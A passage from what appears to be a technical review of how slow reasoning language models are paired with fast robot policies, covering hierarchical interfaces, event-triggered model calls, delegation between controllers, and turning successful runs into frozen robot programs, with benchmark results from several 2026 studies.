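Berman and colleagues found direct evidence that the interface matters by changing it while keeping the model the same. They gave the models a cursor they could move over the gripper camera's image to find out which object lay underneath and how far away it was. On ten of the LIBERO tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32%. Showing the model the same kind of information in a depth map made almost no difference. The model lacked a distance it could use in a motion command, and Chu and colleagues' agent got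 such numbers by writing programs to process the depth data. The agent in *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) had access to the simulator's internal state, so it didn't have to work out the scene from images, and it reached 84.9% on LIBERO.

Performance also depends on the model. Astra's success rate on RoboDojo was 25 times that of GPT-5.5 with identical tools. In Du and colleagues' collection, Astra chose its motions numerically and succeeded in 98% of 64 episodes on LIBERO-MAX, another harder version of LIBERO. Berman and colleagues' figure of 5.5% is therefore out of date as a limit on direct control, but their cursor experiment still shows how much one missing measurement can hurt performance.

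The choice of tasks explains much of the remaining disagreement. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 episodes (92.1%) on RoboMME, whose tasks depend on remembering what happened earlier. The best entry on the RoboMME leaderboard had 60.8%. Astra trailed the best policy on RoboDojo's memory tasks, but the software kept only the two latest sets of images in the prompt, which partly determined the score.

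The trained policies in these comparisons also differ in how well their training matches the test. OpenVLA and π0, two VLAs, exceed 90% on the original LIBERO tasks but score zero on LIBERO-PRO, so any system that doesn't depend on training examples will look good beside them there. On RoboCasa365 kitchen tasks that were missing from its initial training, the VLA GR00T N1.5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, while Chu and colleagues' agent succeeded 28.1% of the time. After further training on demonstrations of those tasks, GR00T reached 42.1%. A slow model is most valuable on tasks for which nobody has collected demonstrations, and a fast copy of it would also be most useful on those tasks.

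### Choosing what to copy

A task is a good candidate for copying if the slow model completes it repeatedly and something other than the model can confirm each success. The lower the success rate, the longer it takes to collect successful examples. In Du and colleagues' RoboDojo data, Astra made about 50 moves per episode, and in their timing tests it typically took 32 seconds to decide on a move, so an episode lasts nearly half an hour. At the 60% success rate for pushing the T-shaped block, 100 successful runs would take about three days on one simulator. At the 2% rate for building a tower, they would take about three months. Token use would grow in the same proportion. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* reports 1.13 billion tokens for 50 RoboDojo episodes under direct control, or about 23 million per episode. A short trial can rule out the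 worst candidates, though not with certainty, because a task with no successes in 50 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%.

The independent check matters because a model can wrongly conclude that it has finished. In 59 of its 104 failures on LIBERO-PRO, Chu and colleagues' agent reported that it was done after satisfying its own interpretation of the instruction. In 14 episodes, for example, it pulled a drawer out by 62 to 136 mm when the benchmark required more than 140 mm. Du and colleagues found that in nearly a tenth of grasp failures, Astra kept lifting or carrying with an empty gripper. Measuring the drawer or weighing what the gripper holds would catch both kinds of error. The check should also run at the end of the episode. Chu and colleagues counted an episode as a success if the robot met the goal at any moment, even if it later undid it, and a fast policy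 trained on such an episode could learn to undo it too.

A fast policy that copies a slow model shouldn't be expected to gain precision or quick reactions that the slow model lacks. If the slow model misjudges depth by a centimetre, its recordings show the gripper closing in the wrong place. The fast policy can look at the scene far more often, so in principle it could correct for a slipping block or follow a moving one, but the recordings contain no examples of either. Those would have to come from other sources, such as human demonstrations or practice in simulation.

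When a trained policy can already do a task, it may be best to let it run without a language model intervening. Berman and colleagues let language models accept, edit or replace the motions proposed by MolmoAct, a VLA. On the standard LIBERO tasks, every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone, and performance dropped more with Mythos Preview than with some older models because it overruled good suggestions too often. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself, Mythos Preview solved a significant share.

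## Calling the slow model less often

Calling the slow model less often reduces waiting without replacing the model, though each call still takes as long as before. The slow model makes the decisions that need reasoning, a fast policy moves the arm, and the two exchange messages only occasionally.

How often the slow model must be called depends on how long its instructions stay valid. "Pick up the cup by its handle" stays valid for a whole grasp, while "Move 3 cm to the left" is out of date as soon as the arm has moved.

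### What the slow model passes down

The simplest message the slow model can send the fast policy is a sentence, like the subtasks that Hi Robot sends its VLA. Any slow model can write one, but "grasp the cup" leaves out which side to approach from, how far to turn the wrist and how hard to squeeze. The fast policy has to supply these details from its training, and it must also be trained to follow short instructions.

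A language model can also mark the target on the camera image to show the policy its position. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of connecting language models to trained policies over more than 470,000 simulated episodes. On the memory tasks of RoboMME, Gemini 3.8 Flash did far better when it sent a VLA short instructions than when it chose gripper poses itself. When it also marked the target point on the image, the pair did better than the VLA alone. A path drawn across the image also conveys position. A pixel has no depth, so the policy must still work out how far away the target is, and the mark is wrong once the object or the camera moves. Qin and colleagues also describe CoT-VLA, which predicts a picture of the next goal. The picture shows the arrangement to aim for, but the policy must work out how to reach it.

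Helix and GR00T N1 pass vectors from the slow model to the fast policy instead. During training, the vectors come to carry whatever helps the fast policy, including details that are hard to put into words. But people can't read the vectors, and the fast policy works only with the slow model it trained with. Commercial cloud models normally return text but not their internal vectors, so this design suits open models that an engineer can run locally.

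The slow model can also pass the fast policy its key-value cache, the stored results that let a server avoid reprocessing a long prompt. The fast policy can then look up details that a single vector would lose, but the cache is far bigger, and people can't read either one.

### How old the advice can be

In Helix, the fast policy issues about 25 commands for each vector from the slow model, and in GR00T N1 it issues 12. The policy therefore has to work with vectors that are always slightly out of date.

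*HiRT* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) trained a small policy to act on the latest stored vector from a 7-billion-parameter model while the large model computed the next one. During training, the vector came from a randomly chosen earlier image, so the policy learned to combine an old vector with a new image. On a real arm with still objects, HiRT succeeded in 70.0% of attempts at 9.8 Hz, and a version that ran the large model for every action succeeded in 71.3% at 4.1 Hz. When the objects moved at about 1 cm per second, HiRT succeeded in 75% of attempts and the other version in 48%. RT-1, an older small policy, was the fastest at 20 Hz but succeeded in only 18%, so speed alone wasn't enough. The objects moved at a tenth of the speed at which delays seriously hurt performance in VLALagBench, so the result is weak evidence that HiRT would work on a fast conveyor.

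Driving is a harder test because the road keeps changing. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, started from LMDrive, a driving agent with 7 billion parameters. LMDrive takes 89 milliseconds per decision, but the simulator expects a command every 50 milliseconds, so the agent sends every command twice. The researchers added a network of 337 million parameters that reads the large model's cache and the current camera frame at every step. The large model adds a new frame to the cache only every fourth step. As with HiRT, training used caches of random age.

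On 32 routes, the average share of the route completed rose from 37.0% to 94.0%. When the researchers ran the same new network at the old rate, repeating each command, it still completed 82.1%. Most of the gain came from the added network, and fresher images accounted for the last 12 points. The car also hit other vehicles 11.2 times per kilometre, up from 3.2. Li and colleagues attribute this to the network driving on into traffic it never learned to handle safely. Adding a fast layer to a robot arm is likely to cause a similar problem, because a robot that used to stall may now reach situations its policy was not trained for.

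*Fast-VLA* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) calls the large model just once per episode. This model, which has 4 billion parameters, reads the instruction and the opening camera views, and the system keeps the cache from all 34 of the model's layers. A much smaller network then combines that fixed cache with live images and joint positions to predict 50 commands at a time. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated two-arm tasks, Fast-VLA succeeded in 92.43% of 10,000 episodes. DM0.5, the VLA that supplied the large model, reached 93.45% but needed 11 times as much computing time per step, because it runs the large model again for every chunk of commands.

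The researchers then swapped caches to find out what the small network was using. Success fell below 1% with a cache from a different task, and to 6–8% with one from another episode of the same task. The cache evidently holds the objects' starting positions as well as the task. If somebody rearranged the table just after the first picture, the cache would be wrong in much the same way, and the live images would probably not compensate.

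Refreshing the cache made little difference to the success rate on the simulated LIBERO tasks. Refreshing it with every chunk took 17 large-model calls per episode instead of one. Success rose from 94.7% to 96.5% on the standard tasks and fell from 73.7% to 72.5% on a version with altered scenes. But little changes in LIBERO except what the robot itself moves, and Gong and colleagues did not test changing the goal or instruction in the middle of an episode.

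The large models in these systems are also fast compared with a reasoning model. HiRT's takes about a quarter of a second and Fast-VLA's about a tenth. If a model reasoned for ten seconds, a policy running at 200 Hz would issue 2,000 commands using the same guidance, and none of these experiments covers a delay that long.

### Calling on a clock or on an event

Helix, GR00T N1 and the driving agent call their slow part on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything has happened. A system can instead call it only when something changes or goes wrong. Control engineers already had this idea in 2007, when Paulo Tabuada analysed controllers that recompute a command only when the system has drifted far enough from its last measurement. *CogWAM* (2026), which cites his 2007 paper, applies an event-driven interface to a world-action model, a policy that learns to predict how the scene will change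 as well as what to do. HarnessWAM, another 2026 system, also aims to connect deliberation with the predictions of such a model.

The number of calls to the slow model grows with the length of the task when calls are made on a clock, and with the number of failures when events trigger them. Lai and colleagues measured the difference with their X-Harness system on 50 simulated kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365, with 20 episodes each. Before the test, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon wrote control programs and revised them on training episodes, and the researchers kept the best program for each task. The programs called Awomo-0.5I, a world-action model, which produced most of the motion.

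| Use of the language model during the task | Successes in 1,000 episodes | Tokens per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None, programs alone | 656 | 0 |
| Called when a trigger fires | 773 | 207,300 |
| Called at every subgoal (earlier version) | 768 | 356,900 |

The triggers are mostly physical signs of failure, with some brief progress checks. When one fires, the language model takes over for up to 24 turns, looking at a new image after each action. Just over half of the episodes needed no rescue turn, which is why the triggered version used 42% fewer tokens. The gap between 773 and 768 is too small to mean anything, and the two versions had different tools, so the results suggest only that triggered calls did about as well with far fewer tokens. The published score of Awomo-0.5I alone is 64.4%, so the programs without rescue had hardly improved on it.

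Calling the model helps most on tasks that the programs do badly. In an earlier run with Gemini 4 Argon alone, calling the model at every subgoal raised success from 29.2% to 60.4% on tasks where the programs had failed more than half of their training episodes. On tasks where the programs had succeeded at least 85% of the time, the calls raised success only from 90.5% to 93.2%. An engineer can therefore switch the model off in advance for the reliable tasks. Doing so for 17 of the 50 tasks still left 758 successes.

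How the language model rescues an episode matters as much as when. When the model could veto a trigger, successes fell from 773 to 731. Lai and colleagues also tried letting the model replace the running program with a new, untested one. On three other sets of tasks, where practice had already improved the program, these replacements rescued 9 episodes and caused 45 others to fail. Rescues by a weak model can be worse than none. With an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, running locally in place of the cloud models, success was 57.3%, against 65.6% with the programs alone.

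Event-based calls can also miss mistakes. A trigger that detects stalls and empty grippers won't fire when the robot smoothly puts away the wrong cup. Calling the model at fixed intervals gives it a chance to catch the mistake within one interval, if it recognises it. For tasks where such mistakes are likely, a few scheduled checks in addition to the triggers seem worth the extra tokens.

### Who decides which controller acts

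In X-Harness, programs and physical triggers determine when the language model takes part. Many other systems let the language model choose, with mixed results.

*Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of combining Astra with a VLA on 20 RoboLab tasks, with three attempts at each. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Arrangement | Success | Minutes per attempt | Successes per hour |
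|---|---|---|---|
| Astra alone | 90.0% | 10.5 | 5.1 |
| Astra chooses at each step whether to act or hand over | 58.3% | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| The VLA proposes each action and Astra refines it | 96.7% | 14.8 | 3.9 |

When Astra was free to delegate, it handed over most of the actions, even where the VLA was unreliable. This saved more than half of the time, but nearly a third of the attempts failed. It still gave the most successes per hour, so it could be the right choice where a failed attempt only wastes time. Reviewing every proposal gave the highest success rate, but it doesn't reduce the number of calls because Astra has to think at every step. It also succeeded in only four more of the 60 attempts than Astra alone. The researchers had tuned the system on these same 20 tasks. On all 120 RoboLab tasks, the final version succeeded 83.3% of the time.

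Berman and colleagues saw the reverse when language models edited MolmoAct's motions. MolmoAct was probably better at those tasks than the language models were, whereas in Wu and colleagues' tests Astra was much better than the VLA it was correcting.

A simpler change saved time without the losses of free delegation. Wu and colleagues let Astra send several actions in one answer, typically to approach, grasp and retreat, without looking in between. Success rose from 83.3% to 90.0%, and the time per attempt fell from 14.6 minutes to 10.5. Astra used the option in about 30% of cases, with three actions on average. Stretching each action over 30 control steps instead of 8 halved the time per attempt but cut success from 58.3% to 21.7%. Astra chose similar targets whatever the length, so longer actions moved the arm more slowly until the episode ran out of steps. Starting the next call while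 the arm was still moving also lowered success, because Astra did not account for where the arm would be.

Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, looked more closely at what delegation gains and loses. EBench has 26 simulated tasks for a two-armed mobile robot in homes, shops and factories. Astra could choose its own gripper targets or hand control to a trained policy for up to ten seconds of robot time. The researchers ran the same 510 episodes with and without that option, using two policies, π0.5 and the world-action model InternW0-Δ.

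| | π0.5 | InternW0-Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Astra alone | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Policy alone | 41.4% | 49.2% |
| Astra with the policy | 53.0% | 56.0% |
| Episodes won only with the policy available | 91 | 96 |
| Episodes won only by Astra alone | 59 | 49 |
| Better of the two on each task, picked afterwards | 56.2% | 60.8% |

Astra combined with a policy did better than either did alone, but in paired episodes Astra also failed many times with the option to delegate where it had succeeded without it. The gains came mostly on long tasks and on tabletop tasks. When the task was to fold a pair of glasses, put them in a case and close the lid, success rose from 20% with Astra alone to 80% or more when either policy was added. Astra's own motions ran for a median of 1.6 seconds before it saw a new picture, while π0.5 replanned every second and InternW0-Δ three times a second. Neither combination helped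 much on the tasks that need the most precision, such as seating a gear or tightening a nut.

Yao and colleagues found three causes for the losses. First, Astra gave the policy about two-thirds of the control steps almost regardless of the policy's skill. On seven tasks where π0.5 alone succeeded at most 10% of the time, Astra still left it 60% of the steps. Second, Astra's subgoals never reached the policy. Astra might hand over control so that the policy would seat a gear, but the policy received only the original instruction for the whole task and had no way to report back. Third, after the policy's turn, Astra often moved one arm without commanding the other hand to stay closed on what it was holding. A lost grip or similar upset followed within two calls in 17% to 19% of those cases, compared with 7% to 10% when Astra made the same omission after its own motions.

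The last row of the table suggests a simpler method, which is to list the better controller for each task. Such a list would have beaten Astra's own choices with either policy. Its advantage is slightly overstated, because Yao and colleagues picked the better controllers from the same episodes they scored. But X-Harness chose its programs, and the tasks that could do without rescue, from separate training episodes, and those choices held up in the test. Measured success rates look like a better guide than the slow model's judgment of the policy. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a model that had seen the VLA's record of successes and failures would delegate better.

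### What every run still costs

Yao and colleagues report that delegation cut the cost of Astra's tokens from $16.82 per success when it worked alone to $4.99 with π0.5 and $5.49 with InternW0-Δ. Most of the saving came on long tasks, because every call resends the whole history.

The time saved depends on which parts of the task stay with the slow model. In *Harness²* (2026), direct control by the slow model needed one call of about 25 seconds for every five control steps, and an attempt to plug in a charger failed after 33 minutes and 80 calls. When each call instead started a skill that ran by itself with fresh observations, the robot finished the job with 2.6 times fewer calls, but only 1.9 times faster. Grasping, aligning and inserting the plug took 252 seconds. Most of the remaining time went on returning the arm to its starting position, which the slow model still directed a few steps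 at a time. This was the slowest stage even though it was the easiest, and a fixed motion could have handled it.

Tasks with a lot of contact still use many tokens, even with a well-designed layer underneath. *Contact Harness* (2026) uses about 1.5 to 1.9 million tokens per run in simulation, although 96% of the input is stored text, which providers usually charge less for. GenCHiP, which calls the model once, uses about 10,000 tokens per run and 30,000 to 60,000 per success. This implies that GenCHiP fails in most runs, whereas Contact Harness nearly always succeeds. The choice between them depends on how serious a failed insertion is. Neither method uses fewer tokens with practice.

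If a system keeps the slow model in the loop, its cost per success does not fall with repetition. At five dollars per success, a thousand successes cost five thousand dollars. The robot also depends on a connection to the model, at least whenever something goes wrong. In X-Harness, the slow model had to rescue nearly half of the test episodes, and the programs stayed the same afterwards. If the gripper missed the same drawer handle again, the operator would have to pay for the same reasoning again.

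## Turning a successful plan into a program

Consolidation turns a behaviour that a slow model first produced by reasoning into a program or policy that no longer needs the model, so the same reasoning isn't repeated on every run. The most direct way to do this is to have the model write a frozen program, which is code that runs on the robot unchanged and without further model calls.

The idea came before language models could carry it out well. Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* that when Code as Policies appeared in 2022, language models were weak programmers and the system gave them no way to debug their code. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, kept the code for its skills in a library and retrieved it for later tasks. Coding agents in 2026 can run a program on a robot, inspect what went wrong and rewrite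 the program.

### From a list of moves to a function

Suppose a slow model has just put a cup on a plate, choosing each move from camera images. The log of the run contains eight commands, with positions in metres:

1. Move to x = 0.42, y = −0.10, height 0.20, with the fingers 8 cm apart.
2. Lower to height 0.06.
3. Close the fingers.
4. Rise to height 0.20.
5. Move to x = 0.55, y = 0.15.
6. Lower to height 0.075.
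7. Open the fingers.
8. Rise to height 0.20.

Replaying the log works only if the cup and the plate are almost exactly where they were before. The cup is 6 cm wide, which leaves 1 cm between it and each open finger. If the cup has moved 2 cm towards one finger, that finger comes down on the rim.

To turn the log into a program, the model first cuts it into reaching, grasping, carrying and placing stages at the points where the scene changes. It then decides where each number should come from. Talwar and colleagues tell their agent to trust the constants of the robot's workspace, such as the camera's offset and the table's height, and to remeasure any property of an object. In the example, the robot measures the positions of the cup and the plate on every run.

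Other numbers have to be calculated from measurements, and a single run doesn't show which formula is right. The cup is 9 cm tall and the gripper held it 6 cm above the table. The rule could be to grip at two-thirds of the cup's height, 3 cm below the rim, or always 6 cm above the table. On a 12 cm cup these rules give 8, 9 and 6 cm, so the model has to try cups of other heights to find out which rule works.

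Finally, the model adds checks. The program should start only if it can see both objects, should confirm that it is holding something before it moves on, and should look at the result before it reports success. Talwar and colleagues' instructions for stacking toy cups include similar checks: the robot touches the top of the cup to confirm its height, checks the grasp after lifting, and finds the release height by feeling for contact. With these changes, the eight commands become a function:

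```
def put_on(item, support, tries=3):
    for attempt in range(tries):
        clear_view()                        # move the arm out of the picture
        a, b = measure(item), measure(support)
        if a is None or b is None:
            return "unknown"
        grip = 2/3 * a.height               # measured from the item's base
        move(a.x, a.y, a.base + grip + 0.14, opening=a.width + 0.02)
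        move(a.x, a.y, a.base + grip)
        close_gripper()
        lift(0.14)
        if finger_gap() < a.width - 0.01:   # the fingers missed the item
            open_gripper()
            continue
        move(b.x, b.y, b.top + grip + 0.14)
        lower_until_contact(limit=b.top + grip - 0.01)
        open_gripper()
        lift(0.14)
        clear_view()
        a = measure(item)
        if a is not None and rests_on(a, b):
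            return "done"
    return "failed"
```

The function can now handle a bowl and a tray as well as a cup and a plate, if the gripper can hold the object from above. `measure` still needs other software to find the cup in an image. The function also runs open loop while the arm approaches the cup, so it will miss a cup that slides away then.

### Repairing the program before freezing it

The first version of a program usually works on some layouts and fails on others. *ReSkill* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can improve it. The programs consist of stages, each with an entry condition, a completion condition and a retry limit. Each stage returns pass, fail or unknown. An unknown result means the program lacked an observation it needed, and never counts as success. After a failed run, a coding agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 looks for the earliest stage that went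 wrong and rewrites that stage or reorders the stages.

Many repairs don't help. When Sun and colleagues compared 317 pairs of successive versions on the same layouts, the newer version did better in only 47%. They therefore test each candidate on three layouts, then on a full set of eight, then on further layouts with different starting conditions. If a candidate passes, they compare it with the current program on test layouts whose records the coding agent never sees. They made these rules stricter over time because candidates kept improving on the eight development layouts but not elsewhere.

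One task was to put a tape measure, a hammer, a wrench and a pair of pliers into matching slots. Successive versions of the program succeeded on 20, 24 and 33 of 40 layouts. The next two repairs changed how the robot placed the pliers and lowered the count to 26 and 27, so the system discarded both and returned to the version that had scored 33. The agent then found that the tape measure could sit in its slot at a tilt. It added code to measure the tilt and press down the raised side, and the final version succeeded on 38 layouts.

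An agent repairs programs better if it receives a report on every stage. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, tested this in simulation on five difficult tasks, including hanging a wrench on a hook and plugging in a USB-C cable. When the agent learned only how each episode ended, its programs reached 25% success on new layouts. Reports on every robot motion raised this to 36%, and reports on every skill the program called raised it to 52%. In the wrench task, the agent that saw only the outcome kept rewriting the final reach, although the mistake was an earlier wrong estimate of the position of the wrench's ring. Its programs reached 7% success, compared with 90% for the agent that saw every skill's result. Reporting only the outcome worked best when the mistake was visible at the end, as with a syringe left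 lying across the opening of its box.

### Frozen programs on real robots

In *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program for each of eight tasks on a real robot with two arms and three cameras. The model could run its code on the robot, build simulations, and ask a person to guide the arms through the task by hand. A person could reset the scene at most ten times per task, not counting resets for demonstrations. The team then froze each program and ran it 30 times. The programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials, or 92.1%.

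| Task | Successes in 30 trials | Minutes per trial | Successes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a charger | 30 | 1.65 | 36 |
| Plate pieces of chicken | 29 | 1.12 | 52 |
| Nest cups | 28 | 1.58 | 35 |
| Turn a parcel | 28 | 0.97 | 58 |
| Put flowers in a vase | 27 | 1.37 | 39 |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 27 | 2.23 | 24 |
| Pack a pair of shoes | 27 | 2.27 | 24 |
| Pack bags of bread | 25 | 1.93 | 26 |

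The last column is calculated from the other two and excludes the time needed to set up the next trial. Because these programs run without a model, the arm no longer waits for decisions, but each task still takes one to two minutes. Any further speedup has to come from faster motion and fewer stops to look.

The same study used charger insertion to test what helps an agent write a good program. The agent could also ask for advice in words at any time, except in the condition that supplied all the help at the start and the one that limited its practice to simulation.

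| Help available to the agent | Success of the frozen program | Hours of development |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 60% | 5.9 |
| Videos of a person's hands, on request | 73.3% | 3.8 |
| Hand-guided robot demonstrations, on request | 86.7% | 3.7 |
| Advice and robot demonstrations, all at the start | 53.3% | 7.2 |
| Robot demonstrations, with simulation on request | 100% | 2.6 |
| Robot demonstrations, then practice only in simulation | 0% | 3.5 |

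The team developed only one program per condition, and a second attempt might have come out differently. The gap between 86.7% and 100% is four trials, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. The failure in the last row has a clear cause, though. The program couldn't pick up the plug because the agent had tuned its grasping code to clean simulated images and depth readings, while the real depth camera can't measure objects very close to it.

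Practice in simulation can work when the task is more forgiving. Sun and colleagues developed programs for eight real-world tasks, such as putting an apple in a bowl or opening a drawer, in simulations reconstructed from one demonstration per task. The programs succeeded in 72 of 80 trials in simulation and 62 of 80 on the real robot. Plug insertion is probably harder largely because a plug has to be within a millimetre or so of its socket, whereas an apple can land anywhere in the bowl.

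The two studies also differ on how much demonstrations help. Sun and colleagues tested them on four simulated tasks. On the two longer tasks, a demonstration led to the first success much sooner, after 0.7 hours instead of 3.6 for building a tower. But the best programs written with and without a demonstration differed by at most one layout solved. Their agent had unlimited practice in simulation, while the agent in *ACE-CaP-0* had ten resets. Demonstrations probably help most when practice is limited.

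A program can also be more reliable than direct control by a slow model. On ten RoboDojo tasks, Sun and colleagues' programs succeeded in an average of 83.6% of episodes, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 36.0% when it chose every move itself. Astra completed the tower task 2% of the time, while the program succeeded in all 37 recorded episodes. The comparison is uneven because the programs could read depth images and Astra couldn't. The 83.6% is also probably a little high, since it includes episodes that the researchers used to choose between versions. Still, a program's author can measure distances and correct the same mistake over dozens of versions, which a model acting live can't do.

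### Programs that react many times a second

Most of the programs above make the robot move to a target, stop, look and move again. In *Pixel Code Policy* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent wrote programs that work more like trained policies, turning camera images directly into a stream of commands. The agent had 50 recordings of an expert doing the task by remote control, but no access to the robot or a simulator.

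Each program has three parts. The first extracts a few visual features with older computer-vision methods that need no neural network, such as matching a small picture of a hole against the camera image. The second keeps track of which stage the task has reached and remembers what the cameras can no longer see. The third produces the motion, often by blending the recorded ones:

next motion = w₁ × recorded motion 1 + w₂ × recorded motion 2 + …

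The more closely a recording's visual features match what the robot sees now, the larger its weight w. The agent fits the program's numerical parameters to some of the recordings, then runs the program on the others to measure how much its commands differ from the expert's. If they differ too much, the agent rewrites the code.

One call takes less than 19 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and produces 16 commands, which the robot carries out at 15 Hz, so computing takes up less than 2% of the time. On 15 real tasks with 20 trials each, the programs succeeded in 84.7% of trials, while π0.5, further trained on the same recordings, succeeded in 41.7%. When the task was to push a narrow pin into a small hole, the program succeeded in 19 of 20 trials and π0.5 in 5. Writing a program took 3.8 hours and 112 million tokens on average, and training π0.5 took 7.4 hours on one graphics card.

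The average leaves out a sixteenth task, tying a knot, which the program never completed before the agent received feedback on its failures. Counting that task as zero would lower the average to 79%. On the simulated RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark, the programs reached 78.24% and π0.5 reached 70.66%. Fast-VLA, the system that calls its large model once per episode, reached 92.43%, though it may have been trained on different data. So the results don't show that programs beat trained policies in general.

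Jiang and colleagues' method needs many recordings. Its success rate on the pin task was 0% with 1 demonstration, 50% with 10 and 95% with 50. The recordings could in principle come from a slow model's successful runs, but the programs depend on copying small movements made during contact, and a model that sets one target at a time makes few of those. Jiang and colleagues also mention RAX, another 2026 system, which builds skills by exploring online instead of using demonstrations.

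When nothing in a task moves unexpectedly, a slow model can find a fast program by practice alone. Zhang and colleagues asked Astra to play a simulated piano with two robot hands. Astra wrote a program that sends 45 joint commands every 0.05 seconds, many times faster than it could have chosen them one call at a time. It improved the program over 33 simulated attempts in 34 minutes, without demonstrations or a trained policy. On a two-handed version of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the program reached an F1 score of 0.902, where 1 means that every written note sounds and no wrong ones do. A recorded performance by a policy trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.886 in the same set-up. On a 117-note excerpt from a Chopin nocturne, Astra's program reached only 0.599 after 150 attempts.

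Zhang and colleagues then gave the "Twinkle" program other music without changing the program. It played a C major scale as well as it had played the original tune, with an F1 of 0.903, but scored only 0.556 on a D major scale, which uses two black keys. Astra also produced a fixed list of joint positions for "Twinkle", which scored 0.920 when played back. The piano doesn't move, so replay was enough for that tune, and the program was useful only because it could also play other music.

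### Skill libraries and the models that use them

Programs are much easier to write when functions for the difficult parts already exist. In *CaP-X* (2026), a framework for testing coding agents on robots, the agent writes a Python program on each turn. The program can call ready-made functions for perception and motion, and it runs to its end before the agent sees the result. According to Talwar and colleagues, *CaP-X* found that higher-level functions help small models most.

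Open-robot-skills is a public library of such functions, with 30 skills and 72 scripts. Eleven are for perception and eight for grasping, and the rest cover tracking, planning, motion, placing and checking. Each skill is a folder of scripts with a text file that explains when to use it, what it needs and how it can end. A program can call a skill directly, or an agent can copy its code and change it. Chen and colleagues credit the library to *GaP* (2026), a system that assembles skills into a graph, improves it in simulation and then runs it repeatedly on a robot. *GaP* itself lists 51 initial skills under the name MORSL.

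Chen and colleagues gave this library and expert-written scripts for the five tasks to ten agents, each a different combination of model and reasoning effort. Each agent wrote a program and then repaired it twice.

| Model | First program | After two repairs | New code in the first program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, very high effort | 45% | 74% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 77% | 18% |
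| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 64% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 48% | 4–7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | 46% | 4–7% |

Programs written by people succeeded 82% of the time. Opus 5 at a slightly lower effort setting nearly matched them, rising from 41% to 81%. Most of the scores are the best a program reached on the new layouts within two repairs, so they somewhat overstate the agents' performance.

Four of the five models in the table began within two points of one another, but only two of those four improved much. The models that improved most also wrote more code of their own, while the others mostly recombined what was already in the library. Astra controls robots directly very well, but its result suggests that a model that is good at choosing moves is not always good at repairing programs. It may therefore help to use one model to work out the task and another to write the code.

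The study also gives a rough idea of what a program costs. The researchers spent $36,500 on about 2,500 editing sessions and an estimated $70,000 on computing for about 27,600 simulated attempts, or about $15 per session and $2.50 per attempt. A program that took three sessions and 30 attempts would cost about $120. Astra's tokens cost $5 to $17 per success on the EBench tasks, depending on whether it worked with a trained policy, so a working program would pay for itself after 7 to 24 successes. Difficult tasks cost much more. Sun and colleagues' hardest four needed 25 to 69 versions, and 69 editing sessions would cost about $1,000 before any simulation.

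### Written lessons still need the model

Researchers also use the word "skill" for written advice that a language model reads before it acts. In *Real2Gym* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent practises in simulations rebuilt from videos and then writes lessons from what it has learned. Each lesson describes when it applies, where the gripper should go relative to an object, how to tell whether a step has worked, and what to do if it hasn't. On the next attempt, the model reads the lessons and writes new code as it goes.

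In simulation, the lessons raised the number of tasks solved from 9 to 11 out of 12 in one set of scenes and from 10 to 11 in another. They barely changed how often the system called the model, with the average going from 14.6 to 12.8 responses per run in the first set and from 13.4 to 14.3 in the second. Runs became about a fifth shorter but still took six minutes. On a real arm, lessons from simulation raised success by 55 percentage points, but every run still depended on the model.

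Talwar and colleagues also use written skills, with a 27-billion-parameter model running on a single workstation. Their instructions described how to stack one pair of blue cups, push one cylinder into a hole and put one ring on a rod. With these, the model succeeded in 30 of 45 trials on nine related tasks with other colours, sizes or shapes, taking 3.4 to 67.5 minutes per trial. After completing a task, it took half as long to repeat it with the objects moved. A function like `put_on` would be far quicker for cups of any size, but it couldn't fit a triangular block into a triangular hole, which needs a different turn of the wrist. Text is the better form for a skill until the task stops changing, when code becomes better.

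Written rules and code can also work together. Sun and colleagues' agent keeps a file of rules it has learned, such as to grip tall objects above their centre of mass, and reads it when it starts writing a new program. The model uses the rules only during development, and the robot runs the code.

### Where programs fail

Contact is the most common source of trouble. Of the 18 failures in Sun and colleagues' real-robot trials, eight happened while the robot was handling an object, mostly when a brush lost touch with the block it was sweeping or a block slipped as one arm passed it to the other. Sweeping succeeded in only 4 of 10 trials. In Chen and colleagues' study, the robot had to insert a USB-C plug with 0.15 mm of clearance on each side. Opus 5's programs succeeded every time when it had the experts' scripts, but only 20% of the time when it had just the general library. Knowing how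 to approach the socket evidently mattered more than coding ability.

Agents also struggle to reason about the shape of the object a robot is holding. In Chen and colleagues' syringe task, the robot had to turn a 150 mm syringe upright to drop it through a 55 mm opening. Of 19 first programs that agents wrote without expert scripts, 17 carried or released the syringe lying flat above the opening. Later versions usually corrected this with a fixed height and a retry. None built a model of the syringe and the box that would have ruled out collisions in general.

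Soft objects are difficult for programs, but some programs handle them well. The lowest score in *ACE-CaP-0* was for packing soft bags of bread. Chen and colleagues' programs pushed a cable into its port in 55% of attempts when the cable lay fairly straight, but in only 24% when it curved most. Jiang and colleagues' programs folded a towel in all 20 trials and a garment in 19, probably because the agent could copy 50 demonstrations of how the cloth should move.

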